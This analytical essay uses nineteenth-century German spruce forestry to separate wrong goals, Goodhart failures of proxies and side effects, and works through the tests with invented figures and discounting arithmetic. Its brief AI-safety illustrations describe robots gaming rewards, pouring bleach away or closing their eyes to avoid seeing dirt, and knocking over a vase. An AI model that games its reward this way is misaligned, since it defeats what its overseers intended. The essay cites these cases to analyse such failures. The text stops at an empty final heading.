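# Wrong goals, failed proxies and side effects: three kinds of failure in the case of scientific forestry

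## The planted spruce forest and three kinds of failure

Scientific forestry is the management of woodland by survey, measurement and long-term planning. It took shape in the German states, chiefly Prussia and Saxony, between about 1765 and 1800. During the nineteenth century its practitioners replaced much old mixed woodland with planted conifers, especially Norway spruce, and foresters in France, British India and the United States followed their example. The political scientist James C. Scott retold this history in the opening chapter of *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book on why ambitious state schemes fail. The story is now a common warning about what happens when an institution maximizes one simple quantity.

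Scott's chapter contains support for three diagnoses of what went wrong in the spruce forest, so the failure is less clear than the warning suggests. The state may have wanted the wrong thing. It may have wanted something sensible, but its foresters tracked it with a measure that stopped reflecting that goal once they tried to increase it. Or the state may have got what it wanted, and other people were harmed as a result.

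### The forest as revenue

According to Scott, early modern rulers saw their forests mainly as a source of income. Exaggerating "only slightly", he reduces their interest to a single number, the yearly revenue from timber. He grants that they also cared about ship timber, building wood and fuel for their subjects, and that they protected game for the royal hunt. But the revenue figure left out most of the forest, including leaves for fodder and thatch, twigs for bedding and fencing, bark for tanning and medicines, and sap for resin. It also left out most of what villagers did there, from grazing and charcoal-making to worship.

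Scott first writes that the state ignored these uses. In a note, he passes on the historian Ramachandra Guha's correction that "ignored" is the wrong verb, because officials typically tried to control or stamp out whatever interfered with their plans. The correction matters because an official who drives cattle out of a plantation knows about the grazing and is trying to stop it.

Fear of running out of wood led officials to look for new methods. The historian Henry Lowood, in his chapter "The Calculating Forester" in Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider's *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990), places the alarm after the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763. A survey of the Palatinate from the following years described woods so ruined in places that hardly a bird could fly from tree to tree. Foresters customarily divided a wood into as many plots as the trees needed years to grow, cut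 one plot a year, and assumed that equal areas held equal amounts of wood. This worked reasonably well for underwood on a short cycle, but not for tall timber. It also measured only area, while treasury officials wanted to know how much wood they had. These officials had studied cameral science, the German university subject concerned with running a prince's finances and domains.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, began around 1760 to campaign for counting the wood itself. He sent his assistants through the forest side by side, a few yards apart, carrying nails in several colours, one for each size of tree. Each man looked to the same side, judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with the matching nail. At the end of the day Beckmann subtracted the unused nails from the original supply to find the number of trees of each size. He then multiplied each number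 by the amount of wood he had learned from experience to expect from a tree of that size.

A more mathematical generation followed. Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor, treated the tree as a cone and calculated its volume. To find out how much of a stack of firewood was air, he had a cord of about 110 cubic feet chopped into small pieces, measured them, and calculated that 14 to 18 cubic feet had been empty space. Others poured water, and later sand, into boxes of wood for the same purpose. This work produced the *Normalbaum*, a standard tree that existed only in treatises, and the "experience tables" that went with it. A forester could use such a table to look up the amount of wood in, say, a typical sixty-year-old pine on good soil, given its height and circumference. The tables generally made no allowance for regional differences. Scott at one point credits the standard tree to Beckmann,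 but according to Lowood, Beckmann counted real trees and the standard tree came after him.

Using the tables, a forester could work up from the tree to the stand to the whole forest, add growth rates, and convert the result into money. Georg Hartig, who with Heinrich Cotta wrote the standard manuals, set the rule: "always deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood." "Constant" here means sustained yield, a harvest that foresters can repeat indefinitely without depleting the forest. One of Hartig's fold-out tables extended a cutting plan into the twenty-first century. Scott lists a "relatively short time horizon" among the causes of the later trouble, but the founders thought a great deal about the long run, at least on paper.

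### From the tables to the trees

Up to this point, foresters had simplified the forest mostly on paper. Lowood names "minimum diversity" as one of the principles of the new science, by which he largely means a way of counting in which foresters assigned trees to classes, measured a sample plot, and assumed that individual differences would cancel out in the total. For Scott, the decisive step came when foresters began to make the forest itself resemble their records. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time and in straight rows.

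Foresters had good practical reasons for doing so. A crew with little training could work a uniform stand by following a few written rules. Logs of similar length and width were easier to forecast and sell. Norway spruce was hardy, grew fast and fetched a good price. According to Scott, foresters had first planted it to restore exhausted mixed woods, and the profits from that first crop were so large that few of them made much effort to return to mixed woods.

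A rotation, the time from planting a stand to felling it, was about eighty years for the spruce. Scott judges the experiment a resounding success over the first rotation. The new stands reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and raised the return on forest land. But peasants lost the grazing, food, raw materials and medicines that the older forest had given them, which Scott calls a disaster for them. The foresters themselves ran into trouble with the second planting, when many pure stands that had grown excellently the first time grew markedly worse. Scott quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who in 1968 put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

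Foresters responded with what they called forest hygiene. They put up nest boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees, brought in ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after, and reintroduced several species of spider. Scott finds it striking that the foresters made these repairs while the forest still consisted of one species of tree.

He also concedes that the uniform forest never fully existed. Storms, insects and the terrain disrupted the pattern, and people nearby kept grazing their animals and taking firewood because no one could police so large an area.

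### A parable and its rival

Scott heads this part of his chapter "A Parable" and says he is using forestry as a metaphor for how powerful institutions know and reshape the world. He wants a pattern that he can also apply to city planning, collective farms and resettled villages. That is a reasonable aim, but a writer who needs a pattern will pick the features that fit it, so his account should be checked more carefully than a history written for its own sake.

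Scott's sources are also uneven. He acknowledges that he mainly follows Lowood on the counting and the tables. Lowood's subject is the rise of quantification, and he gives the damage from monoculture only a few lines in his epilogue. For the failing second crop, Scott relies on Plochmann, whom he quotes from another book, Chris Maser's *The Redesigned Forest*, though he adds that he confirmed the pattern with David Smith, a specialist in forest management at Yale. The parable's history of the harvests, which is needed to decide between some of the diagnoses, therefore has much less support than its history of measurement, which rests on detailed archival work.

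Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, describe an older, opposite story, a "classical forest history" that developed within the profession in the nineteenth century. Its writers commonly argued that over-exploitation had made scientific forestry necessary, and that only strong institutions under expert guidance could sustain forests. Franz Heske gave American foresters a version of this story in 1938, in a passage Lowood reprints. He wrote that a century of systematic management had turned "depleted, abused woods" into well-run forests with steadily rising yields.

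Heske and Scott disagree partly about facts, since rising yields and a loss of a fifth or more cannot both be true of the same stands. But they also judge gains and losses against different baselines. Heske compares the planted forest with the ruined woods that frightened officials in the 1760s. Scott mostly compares it with a diverse old-growth forest, although he reports that bad felling had severely degraded many of those forests before the planting began.

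### Wrong goal, failed proxy, side effect

An *objective* is what an agent or institution tries, or is told, to maximize. The *principal* is the person or body it acts for, which in the forestry case is primarily the state. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. It matters whether timber volume is a proxy for the crown's revenue or for a secure supply of wood over centuries.

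A *misspecified objective*, or wrong goal, is one that would disappoint its principal even if the agent measured it perfectly and achieved it in full. A prince might order his foresters to earn as much as they can from wood, then realize, when they sell it at high prices, that he had wanted cheap fuel for his towns. The foresters made no mistake in carrying out the order, and better measurement would not have given him the cheap fuel.

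In a *Goodhart failure*, a proxy stops tracking its goal because someone is optimizing the proxy. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ordinarily, the amount of bleach the robot uses is a fair sign of how much it cleans, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

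A *side effect* is harm to something of value that the objective does not mention, and it can occur even when the agent achieves the objective. The same paper gives the example of a robot that must carry a box across a room. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot knocks over a vase that is in the way.

Writers use these terms differently, which causes some of the confusion about the forest. Amodei and colleagues group side effects and the bleach problem together under "wrong objective function", because in both cases the designer wrote down an objective that does harm when maximized. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that satisfy a task as its designers defined it but not as they intended it. That description is broad enough to cover both the prince's foresters and the robot with the bleach. The broad category may be good enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but it does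 not help determine whether the Prussian treasury should have wanted something else, measured something else, or left the villagers some land.

Scott's chapter offers some support for each diagnosis. He blames a "razorsharp interest" in a single commodity, which sounds like a wrong goal. He also writes that wood production, the state's main concern, eventually suffered, which suggests a failed proxy. In a note he adds that forestry shifted costs such as lost game and poorer water onto the community without entering them in its own balance sheet. Economists call such costs externalities, and they are side effects in the sense above.

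### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the three kinds of failure apart. Each is about a particular harm, not the whole episode, because one forest can suffer from more than one kind at once.

1. *Perfect proxy*: would the harm remain if the proxy had been perfect?
2. *Full achievement*: would the harm remain if the agent had achieved the goal completely?
3. *Pressure*: does the harm grow with the strength of optimization?
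4. *Constraint*: would a constraint that leaves the goal untouched remove the harm?

A perfect proxy prevents Goodhart failures by definition. If the robot's reward depended on how clean the office actually was, it would get no reward for pouring bleach away. But a perfect proxy doesn't prevent side effects or correct a wrong goal, so the robot would still break the vase and the prince's towns would still pay too much for fuel.

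We can identify harms that fit none of the three categories by asking whether a harm would remain if the foresters fully achieved their goal. Otherwise this seems to be the same question again, since harms from a wrong goal or a side effect would remain and those from a Goodhart failure would not. Suppose a gale flattens a stand whose volume the foresters had recorded to the last cubic foot. The loss happened despite perfect measurement, but it would not have happened if the foresters had achieved their goal, so it is bad luck or bad execution. Harm caused by ignorance is harder to classify. Foresters who did not know how spruce would grow the second time made a poor forecast, but one can also say they used the first harvest as a poor proxy for later ones.

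The pressure test needs the most care. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, hold that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy tracks its goal well across ordinary cases, but hard optimization pushes the system outside that range, where the relation no longer holds.

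More pressure does not always do damage, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Selecting for a high M gives a mixture of high G and high ξ. When the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If, for instance, G and ξ are independent and normal with equal spread, half of every extra unit of M is on average a real gain in G. But if the discrepancy has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are rare but not negligible. The correlation between M and G then turns negative among the very highest values of M, and selecting the top scorers selects the largest errors.

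Harm can also grow with effort when no proxy has failed. Planting twice as much spruce takes pasture from twice as many herds, whatever anyone was measuring. A Goodhart failure differs in that the proxy and the goal rise together for a while, and then the goal stalls or falls while the proxy keeps rising.

The constraint test identifies side effects. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a designer who asks for a task usually means the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". For a forester, that might mean growing as much timber as possible while keeping certain stretches open to cattle. He still aims for the most timber he can get, although he will probably get less. Such a rule does not help the prince, because his aim itself is wrong. Constraints only partly help with a failed proxy. Forbidding the robot to pour bleach down the drain stops one trick, but the robot is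 still rewarded for finding another. Amodei and colleagues also discuss capping the total reward, which can rule out some extreme strategies, but they observe that a cap does not stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

All these answers depend on who counts as the principal. If the principal is the treasury, the loss of grazing is a side effect, but if it is the villagers, the same loss is evidence that the foresters were pursuing the wrong goal.

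### Three forests in invented numbers

The table gives a small example for applying the tests with arithmetic. Its numbers are invented.

| Forest (invented figures) | Timber, first harvest | Timber, each later harvest | Local use per rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mixed forest | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Planted mixed forest | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Pure spruce | 140 | 105 | 0 |

Local use means grazing, fodder and firewood. Both kinds of benefit are measured in the same unit of value, so they can be added together. Whether the state had any reason to add them is part of the argument. All rotations have the same length, and a unit of timber counts the same whenever it is harvested.

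The drop for spruce from 140 to 105 is a quarter, within the range Plochmann gave. The zero for local use exaggerates the loss, since many people went on grazing animals and gathering in the planted stands. Scott compares only the old forest and the spruce plantation, so his account has no equivalent of the middle row, a plantation of several species. That row is needed to separate the effects of planting itself from those of planting a single species. The top row assumes a mixed forest in good condition, and the overcut woods of the 1760s would have yielded less.

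## The view that the foresters were given the wrong goal

A forester who knew every figure in the table could still have planted pure spruce if his orders were to get the most value from the land at an ordinary rate of interest. If later harvests then disappointed his superiors, the fault would lie in the orders. Whether this happened in Germany depends on what the foresters were ordered to do, and historians give more than one account of that.

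### What the states asked of their foresters

The oldest aim was a secure supply of wood. Hans Carl von Carlowitz, who was responsible for the mining industry in Saxony, argued in 1713 that people must not take more wood from a forest than grows back. According to Küster (2013), in *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany*, Carlowitz saw that there was enough ore but feared there might be too little wood to smelt it. Historians have argued since the 1980s over whether the shortage was real or only feared, and Küster compares the fear to modern worries about oil. The aim was reasonable either way, because it made sense for a mining official to guard against a possible shortage.

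Carlowitz's rule limits felling to the amount the forest grows, but it does not require growth to stay high. If growth falls by a quarter and the foresters cut a quarter less, they still obey the rule. The rule therefore gives little protection against a poor choice of trees.

The concern with supply later became part of a wider political doctrine, cameralism, which favoured national self-sufficiency and state control over resources. *The emergence and early development of forest resource economic thought* (Viitala 2016) connects cameralism with the foresters' preoccupation with a regular long-term flow of timber. Cameralists cared about income too. In 1755 one of them, Georg Heinrich Zincke, proposed valuing a forest by the discounted income it would bring in under sustained yield. The goals of revenue and supply did not yet conflict, because a prince could hope that a regular harvest would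 also provide a steady income.

Hartig's rule, the greatest possible constant volume of wood, turned this hope into something a forester could calculate. Under the rule, foresters had to raise the harvest and also keep it level. A stand that yields 140 once and 105 ever after can sustain a constant volume of only 105.

Permanence was still an official principle well into the period of large-scale planting. Von Hagen (1867), in *Die forstlichen Verhältnisse Preußens*, described the Prussian forest administration for foresters in newly acquired territories. His list of general management principles for the state forests begins with *Nachhaltigkeit*, or sustained yield, followed by the choice of species and rotation length. The order of the list is only slight evidence of priorities, but it fits the rest of the record. Küster adds a non-financial motive. In the early nineteenth century many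 Germans came to associate woodland with national identity, and he thinks they planted forests partly to create "German nature".

### Soil rent against forest rent

Soil rent is the present value of all future harvests from a piece of forest land, net of costs, at a chosen interest rate. Viitala finds correct calculations of it in a 1730 book by the English surveyor John Richards, and in early nineteenth-century German works by Johann Wilhelm Hossfeld and Gottlob König. Moog and Bösch (2013) show in *Interest rates in the German forest valuation literature of the early nineteenth century* that the choice of interest rate was already much discussed by then. Wilhelm Pfeil, a leading Prussian forester, recommended something close to soil rent in 1823 but later turned against it. The formula is named after Martin Faustmann, who published it in 1849. About ten years later Max Robert Pressler made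 it the basis of a policy, urging foresters to manage for the highest value of the land.

Suppose an owner pays a planting cost C at the start of each rotation and receives a harvest worth H at the end, after T years. At interest rate r, the value of the bare land is

V = (H − C(1 + r)^T) / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

The numerator is what the owner has left from one rotation at felling, after subtracting the planting cost with compound interest. Dividing it by (1 + r)^T − 1 gives the present value of earning that amount at the end of every rotation, forever. Fuller versions also include yearly management costs and income from thinning.

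The formula also helps an owner decide when to fell. In 1794 Richard Watson, an English bishop and landowner, advised cutting down a tree once its yearly gain in value was less than the interest on its sale price. William Marshall, an agricultural writer, added in 1808 that the owner should also count the annual value of the land, because a standing tree delays the next one. In the planted mixed forest, the timber is worth 120 at eighty years old. At 3 per cent, the money from a sale would earn 3.6 a year. Without planting costs, the land is worth about 12.4, and interest on that is nearly 0.4. An owner who maximizes soil rent therefore fells the stand unless it will add about 4 units of value in the coming year.

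Many German foresters preferred to seek the highest lasting net income from the forest as a whole, which they called forest rent. They had in mind the customary forest, divided into plots, with one felled and replanted each year. A forester with this aim keeps a stand until its yearly growth drops to its average over the whole rotation, which here is 120 divided by 80, or 1.5. If the stand is growing by 2.5 units a year, he leaves it standing, while a follower of Pressler cuts it down. *The German struggle between the 'Bodenreinertragslehre' (land rent theory) and 'Waldreinertragslehre'* (Möhring, 2001) explains that soil rent required shorter rotations and less dense stands than foresters were used to. Soil rent eventually conflicted with sustained yield, which had become the central idea of German forestry.

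Maximizing forest rent is mathematically the same as maximizing soil rent at zero interest. Multiplying V by r gives the yearly income equivalent to owning the land, and as r approaches zero, this income approaches (H − C)/T, the average net income per year, which is the forest rent.

Defenders of forest rent thought that interest was irrelevant to a forest of this kind. Each year's felling paid for the same year's planting, so nobody seemed to be waiting for a return, and the original trees had come free from nature or earlier generations. Viitala answers that the standing trees are still capital, because their owner could sell them and use the money for something else. That seems right as economics, but it does not settle what a state should do with a forest it does not intend to sell. Möhring is dissatisfied with both theories. He thinks forest rent seemed a better guide for people who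 had inherited forests and had to sustain them, but objects that it ignored the scarcity of money.

Some foresters used a special low interest rate for forestry, the *forstlicher Zinsfuss*. Viitala reports that they could defend it by arguing that land was a safe investment, or that states and parishes often ran forests as a public service. He adds the less flattering reason that forests under traditional management could rarely match the market returns on other investments.

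### What the formula recommends

Suppose that an owner starts with bare ground, pays nothing for planting and fells every eighty years. At 3 per cent, a unit of timber eighty years away is worth 1/1.03^80 today, or about 0.094. Call this discount factor d. For the two forests with constant harvests, the value of the land is H divided by about 9.64. The spruce needs a longer sum, because its harvest drops after the first rotation:

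V = 140d + 105(d² + d³ + …) = 140d + 105d²/(1 − d)

The first harvest contributes about 13.2 to this total, and all the later ones together contribute about 1.0.

| Forest (invented figures) | Present value at 3 per cent | Present value at 1 per cent | Long-run timber income per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mixed forest | 10.4 | 82.2 | 1.25 |
| Planted mixed forest | 12.4 | 98.6 | 1.50 |
| Pure spruce | 14.2 | 102.1 | 1.31 |

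A perfectly informed forester who maximizes soil rent plants spruce at an interest rate of either 3 or 1 per cent, even though he knows that the harvest will fall by a quarter and never recover. At 3 per cent, the discount factor is 0.094, so the decline costs him 0.25 × 0.094, or about 2.35 per cent of what the spruce would have been worth without it. At 1 per cent, the discount factor is about 0.45, so the decline costs him about 11 per cent, which is a serious loss but not enough to change his choice. With these numbers, the planted mixed forest is worth more than the spruce only when the interest rate is below about 0.7 per cent.

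A forester following Hartig's rule or maximizing forest rent would instead plant the mixed forest, because it yields 120 at every harvest, while the spruce eventually falls to 105, an eighth less, and stays there. For an owner who discounts at 3 per cent, the spruce is still the best choice and its decline hardly matters. A fall in yields therefore does not by itself show that the foresters failed. A historian also has to establish which mandate they were following and how much later harvests counted under it.

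Leaving out costs makes planting look better than it was. Suppose the old forest renews itself at no cost, while a crew has to plant the spruce at the start of every rotation. At 3 per cent interest, a planting cost of about 3.5 units, a fortieth of the first harvest, would cancel spruce's advantage over the old forest, because the owner pays it eighty years before he sells anything. Spruce still beats the planted mixed forest if both cost the same to establish. But at a high enough rate of interest, an owner maximizing soil rent would not plant at all.

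Officials who planted spruce for a harvest eighty years away were patient by most standards, even if they gave too little thought to the harvest after that. This is a problem for a simple version of the wrong-goal view, in which greedy treasuries sacrificed the future for quick money. An impatient treasury would have felled the old trees and not paid to plant new ones.

### Wrong in whose judgement?

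Suppose a prince orders his foresters to maximize soil rent at 3 per cent. They plant spruce, and the second harvest falls, as they predicted. If he always cared about his descendants' wood supply and now admits he should have given different orders, he misspecified the objective.

A goal is plainly misspecified only if it is wrong by the principal's own considered judgement. Suppose the prince is content with the resulting forest, while an ecologist two centuries later is appalled. The ecologist may well be right about how people should treat forests, but the orders expressed what the prince wanted, on reflection as well as at the time. The two disagree about values, and calling the objective misspecified makes their disagreement sound like a drafting error.

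Bavaria came close to making such a judgement about soil rent, as Mantel (2008) recounts in *Ein Manifest für die Bodenreinertragslehre*. In February 1908 Count Toerring-Jettenbach, a member of the upper chamber of the Bavarian parliament, moved that the state forest administration should consider heavier felling, because it was holding on to surplus old timber. Max Endres, a Munich professor and keen advocate of soil rent, had initiated the motion. Its supporters calculated that the state would gain about 20 million marks a year, when the interest on Bavaria's public debt was about 11 million.

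The government admitted that planning errors had allowed old timber to build up, and it increased felling at once. A parliamentary commission then spent years examining whether the full proposal was feasible. The official reply, presented in 1914, rejected felling the old stands any faster, mainly to protect sustained yield. It also recommended natural over artificial regeneration and called for more mixed stands. Parliament rejected the motion.

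The Bavarian state rejected the soil rent proposal despite a large financial temptation, after having detailed calculations and about five years to consider it. This is good evidence that soil rent would have been the wrong goal for Bavaria by the state's own judgement. It is much weaker evidence that German foresters had been working towards a wrong goal, because Bavaria rejected the proposal before adopting it in full. People within the state also disagreed about the policy, since a member of one of its own chambers had proposed it.

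Soil rent is hard to blame elsewhere too. Viitala writes that opposition to it became the dominant view among forestry scholars and professionals for more than a hundred years. Küster describes well-documented planting, mainly of conifers, from the early eighteenth century, long before Faustmann and Pressler published. Soil rent therefore cannot explain why the planting began, though it may have encouraged later planting and shorter rotations.

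A defender of the wrong-goal view can reply that the state's purpose was broader than its orders to foresters. Cameralists feared that private self-interest would harm the welfare of society and expected the state to correct for it. Bernhard Fernow, a German-born forester who worked in the United States, wrote in 1902 that the state "becomes the guardian of its future members". A state that meant this would have had reason to look beyond the first harvest, and to count the grazing and firewood of its living subjects as well. If local use is added to timber in the example, the old forest and the planted mixed forest are each worth about 15.6 at 3 per cent, against 14.2 for the spruce. These figures understate local use because they count it only at the end of each rotation, although people graze animals and gather wood every year. Soil rent from timber alone would be the wrong goal for such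 a state, even with perfect information.

This reply deserves more weight than a modern ecologist's disapproval because it appeals to purposes that writers close to the state said the state had. But a theory of what states are for doesn't show what any particular state decided. Fernow was also writing long after the planting began. And if Guha is right that officials tried to suppress the villagers' uses of the forest, at least some of those officials knew that local use conflicted with timber production and had chosen timber.

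The wrong-goal diagnosis fits Hartig's mandate least well. A forester who followed Hartig's rule and knew the figures in the table would have planted the mixed forest. If he planted spruce instead because he misjudged later crops from the first, giving him a different goal would not have corrected his mistake.

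## The view that the measure came apart from the goal

Suppose the state wanted the largest harvest its forests could sustain, which was the aim of Hartig's rule. No forester could observe that quantity. Spruce planted in 1800 on an eighty-year rotation would yield its first crop in 1880 and its second in 1960, although slow growth in the second would show earlier. In the meantime, foresters had to go by the growth of the first planted generation. On this diagnosis, they used that growth as a proxy for lasting yield, and choosing the tree that scored highest on it led them to a species whose first crop was unusually good.

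German foresters in the 1960s managed spruce and pine on rotations of 80 to 120 years. Richard Plochmann, whose estimate of a 20 to 30 percent loss Scott quotes, warned in *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason 1969) that one mistake in a hundred years could ruin the result. Mason contrasted this with making washing machines, where a manufacturer can try one design after another and switch when he finds a better one. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes more generally that when outcomes arrive too late to measure, people use intermediate results whose relation to the final goal may be unknown.

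### How spruce could use up the soil

A tree takes nutrients from the soil and returns some of them in its litter, the leaves, needles and twigs it drops. Soil animals, fungi and bacteria turn the litter into humus and release the nutrients, which roots take up again. This cycle runs faster under some trees than others. In a dissertation on forest soils, Lorenz found more carbon in the litter and humus on the ground under conifers than under broadleaved trees, with smaller differences in the mineral soil below. Organic matter also turned over faster under the broadleaved trees, partly because of the quality of their litter and roots.

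When foresters replace a mixed wood with pure spruce, needles tend to build up on the ground. They form a mat of raw humus, which holds nutrients that the roots could otherwise use. Acid water seeping through the mat carries more nutrients out of the soil underneath, sometimes leaving a bleached grey layer. Soil scientists call soil with this layer a podsol. Stickel (1928) pointed out that podsols can form under natural conditions without the soil being poor, but took a podsol created by the forest itself as proof of serious harm. Raw humus over leached soil was normal in Sweden, but foresters in central Europe regarded it as an early sign of decline.

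The first spruces grew in soil that the old forest had built up. Scott describes them as living off this accumulated stock, or mining it. Felling then removed the nutrients in the trunks. According to Scott, foresters also cleared away dead trees and fallen branches, which would otherwise have rotted and helped form new soil. The second planting therefore began with less of the stock. Scott quotes Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), which describes how the nutrient cycle went out of order and eventually almost stopped. Pure spruce dropped by one or two site classes within two or three generations.

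A site class is a grade for how productive a piece of land is, and foresters commonly infer it from the height of the trees at a known age. A forester who graded land by its first spruce crop therefore measured a combination of how much the land could keep producing and how much of its stock the trees were using up. If the soil explanation is right, the extra 35 units in the first spruce harvest of the invented example came from that stock.

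There are reasons to be careful with this explanation. Plochmann himself called the causes very complex and offered only a simplified account. Many of the old woods were also in poor condition before the planting. Some may have lacked only timber, but where the soil was exhausted too, the first spruces had fewer nutrients. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (Axer, Kluckow and Wagner, 2022) reports that about a hundred years ago foresters in some parts of Germany put groups of beech back into spruce stands to maintain or restore soil fertility. This shows that those foresters took the explanation seriously, but it doesn't establish how widely yields fell.

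### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim distinguishes Goodhart's concern, an economist whose inferences break down when the rules change, from that of the social scientist Donald Campbell, who had in mind people who learn to exploit a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants of Goodhart's law.

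*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest kind. Anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for luck. Suppose a forester compares a hundred plantations and copies the best one everywhere. The best one probably owes part of its lead to a sheltered slope or a run of good summers, so the copies will do worse on average. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this happens with every inexact measure. It must have happened in German forests too, but it would not make pure spruce in particular grow worse from one generation to the next on many different sites.

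*Extremal* Goodhart, in which a proxy fails outside its ordinary range, fits the soil explanation better. When spruce grew among beech and oak, good early growth was presumably a fair sign of good later growth, because litter from the other trees helped maintain the soil. That relationship could fail once foresters planted only spruce. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the observer's model was always too simple from cases where the underlying process changes at some boundary. A nutrient cycle that nearly stops sounds like the second kind, but the cycle could also have weakened gradually as the share of spruce rose and led to the same poor second harvest.

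Planting trees is an intervention as well as a selection, so it can also cause *causal* Goodhart, in which the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind. Spruce plantations similarly altered the soil. A causal failure does not require any misunderstanding, since even a forester who knew exactly what spruce did to soil would have found the first crop a poor measure of later ones.

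The forest fits the general definition of causal Goodhart better than it fits any of the detailed causal models. In one model, the regulator acts on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and two sets of test scores become less closely related. Soil fertility is a shared cause of early and late growth, but instead of setting it at a chosen level, foresters depleted it by accident while raising the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and here the extremal and causal ones seem to describe the same events in different ways.

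*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. The usual illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In scientific forestry, the agents could have been forest guards. According to Scott, superiors came to judge a forest by how neat and regular it looked, and a guard with an untidy beat could expect trouble. Such a guard had a reason to clear away dead wood even if leaving it would have improved the soil. This would be an adversarial failure with neatness as the proxy, but a historian would need evidence about what particular guards knew and did to establish that it happened.

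### A bad forecast or a bad way of choosing

A sceptic can say that Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain any of this. On this view, foresters extrapolated their tables for first-generation stands to a second generation that nobody had yet grown, and their predictions were wrong. The objection is hard to dismiss because Manheim and Garrabrant give "out of sample prediction" as a form of extremal Goodhart.

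One way to tell a Goodhart failure from a simple forecasting error is to ask why someone planted spruce. A landowner might plant it for its looks, expect every harvest to match the first, and be wrong by 35 units. He has only made a forecasting error, since he would have planted spruce anyway. A forester who plants it because it has the highest first harvest makes the same error, but his way of choosing led him to it. Between two species with the same lasting yield, he will always choose the one that draws more heavily on the soil, because its first harvest is higher. His method therefore favors species whose later harvests he overestimates, which makes his mistake a Goodhart failure.

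The history supports this reading for only some of the planting. The earliest planters had no complete first rotation to go by. The Goodhart diagnosis is strongest for the foresters who replanted spruce because the first harvest had been profitable. But profit also depends on prices and on the cost of managing a uniform stand, so foresters were not simply choosing the tree that grew most.

The long delay caused much of the damage on either reading. In an economics paper on when to fell a forest whose growth is changing, Gars and Spiro find that an owner loses very little by planning as if present conditions will last, provided he observes changes without much delay and revises his plans. Their result does not apply directly to the choice of species. Still, a farmer whose annual crop exhausted the soil could switch crops after a few bad years, while a forester had committed the land for decades.

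Plochmann still supported pure plantations in some cases. He told Maunder and Mason that Japanese larch should grow among European hardwoods, mainly beech, to protect the soil, but he wanted large pure stands of Douglas fir, an American species. He expected Douglas fir to become highly important because it grew much faster than the native trees on many sites. He also argued that it naturally forms pure stands after fires, and that small groups planted among other trees had blown down in storms. He admitted that foresters had taken about a hundred years to find out which seed sources suited Germany. But fast growth in the early generations had once been the argument for spruce too.

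### The proxy as goal plus error

In the model M = G + ξ, let M be a planting's first harvest, G its lasting yield, and ξ the error, which is the amount by which the first harvest exceeds the lasting yield. The error includes luck and whatever the first crop took from the soil's stock. Suppose a forester is choosing among many possible plantings. Half have a lasting yield of 120 and half a lasting yield of 100, but he can see only the first harvests. He sets a minimum and keeps every planting whose first harvest reaches it.

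How well this works depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. With the thin-tailed error in this example, the chance of an error of at least x falls tenfold each time x rises by 10. With the heavy-tailed error, every error is at least 10, and the chance of an error of at least x is (10/x)². The next table gives the average lasting yield of the plantings he keeps.

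| Minimum first harvest (invented figures) | Thin-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error for poorer plantings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 120 | 119.8 | 116.0 | 116.0 |
| 130 | 119.8 | 118.0 | 109.5 |
| 160 | 119.8 | 113.8 | 100.1 |
| 220 | 119.8 | 111.8 | 100.0 |

A good planting needs an error of 10 to reach a minimum of 130, and a poor one needs an error of 30. With thin-tailed error, the larger error is a hundred times rarer, so almost every planting that passes is good. At a minimum of 220, the required errors are 100 and 120, and the larger one is still a hundred times rarer. Raising the minimum from 130 to 220 therefore neither improves nor reduces lasting yield.

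With heavy-tailed error, the larger error is one-ninth as likely as the smaller one at a minimum of 130. At a minimum of 220, an error of 120 is about 70 percent as likely as an error of 100, so good and poor plantings pass almost equally often. The average of those that pass then falls back towards 110, which the forester could have had by choosing at random, so he would have done better to keep the minimum at 130.

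In the last column, good plantings have thin-tailed errors and poor ones have heavy-tailed errors. A minimum of 120 still helps, but at 160 nearly every planting that passes is a poor one, and the result is worse than choosing at random. This case is closest to the soil explanation, in which spruce had a high first harvest because it used up what later crops would need.

### What the theorems assume

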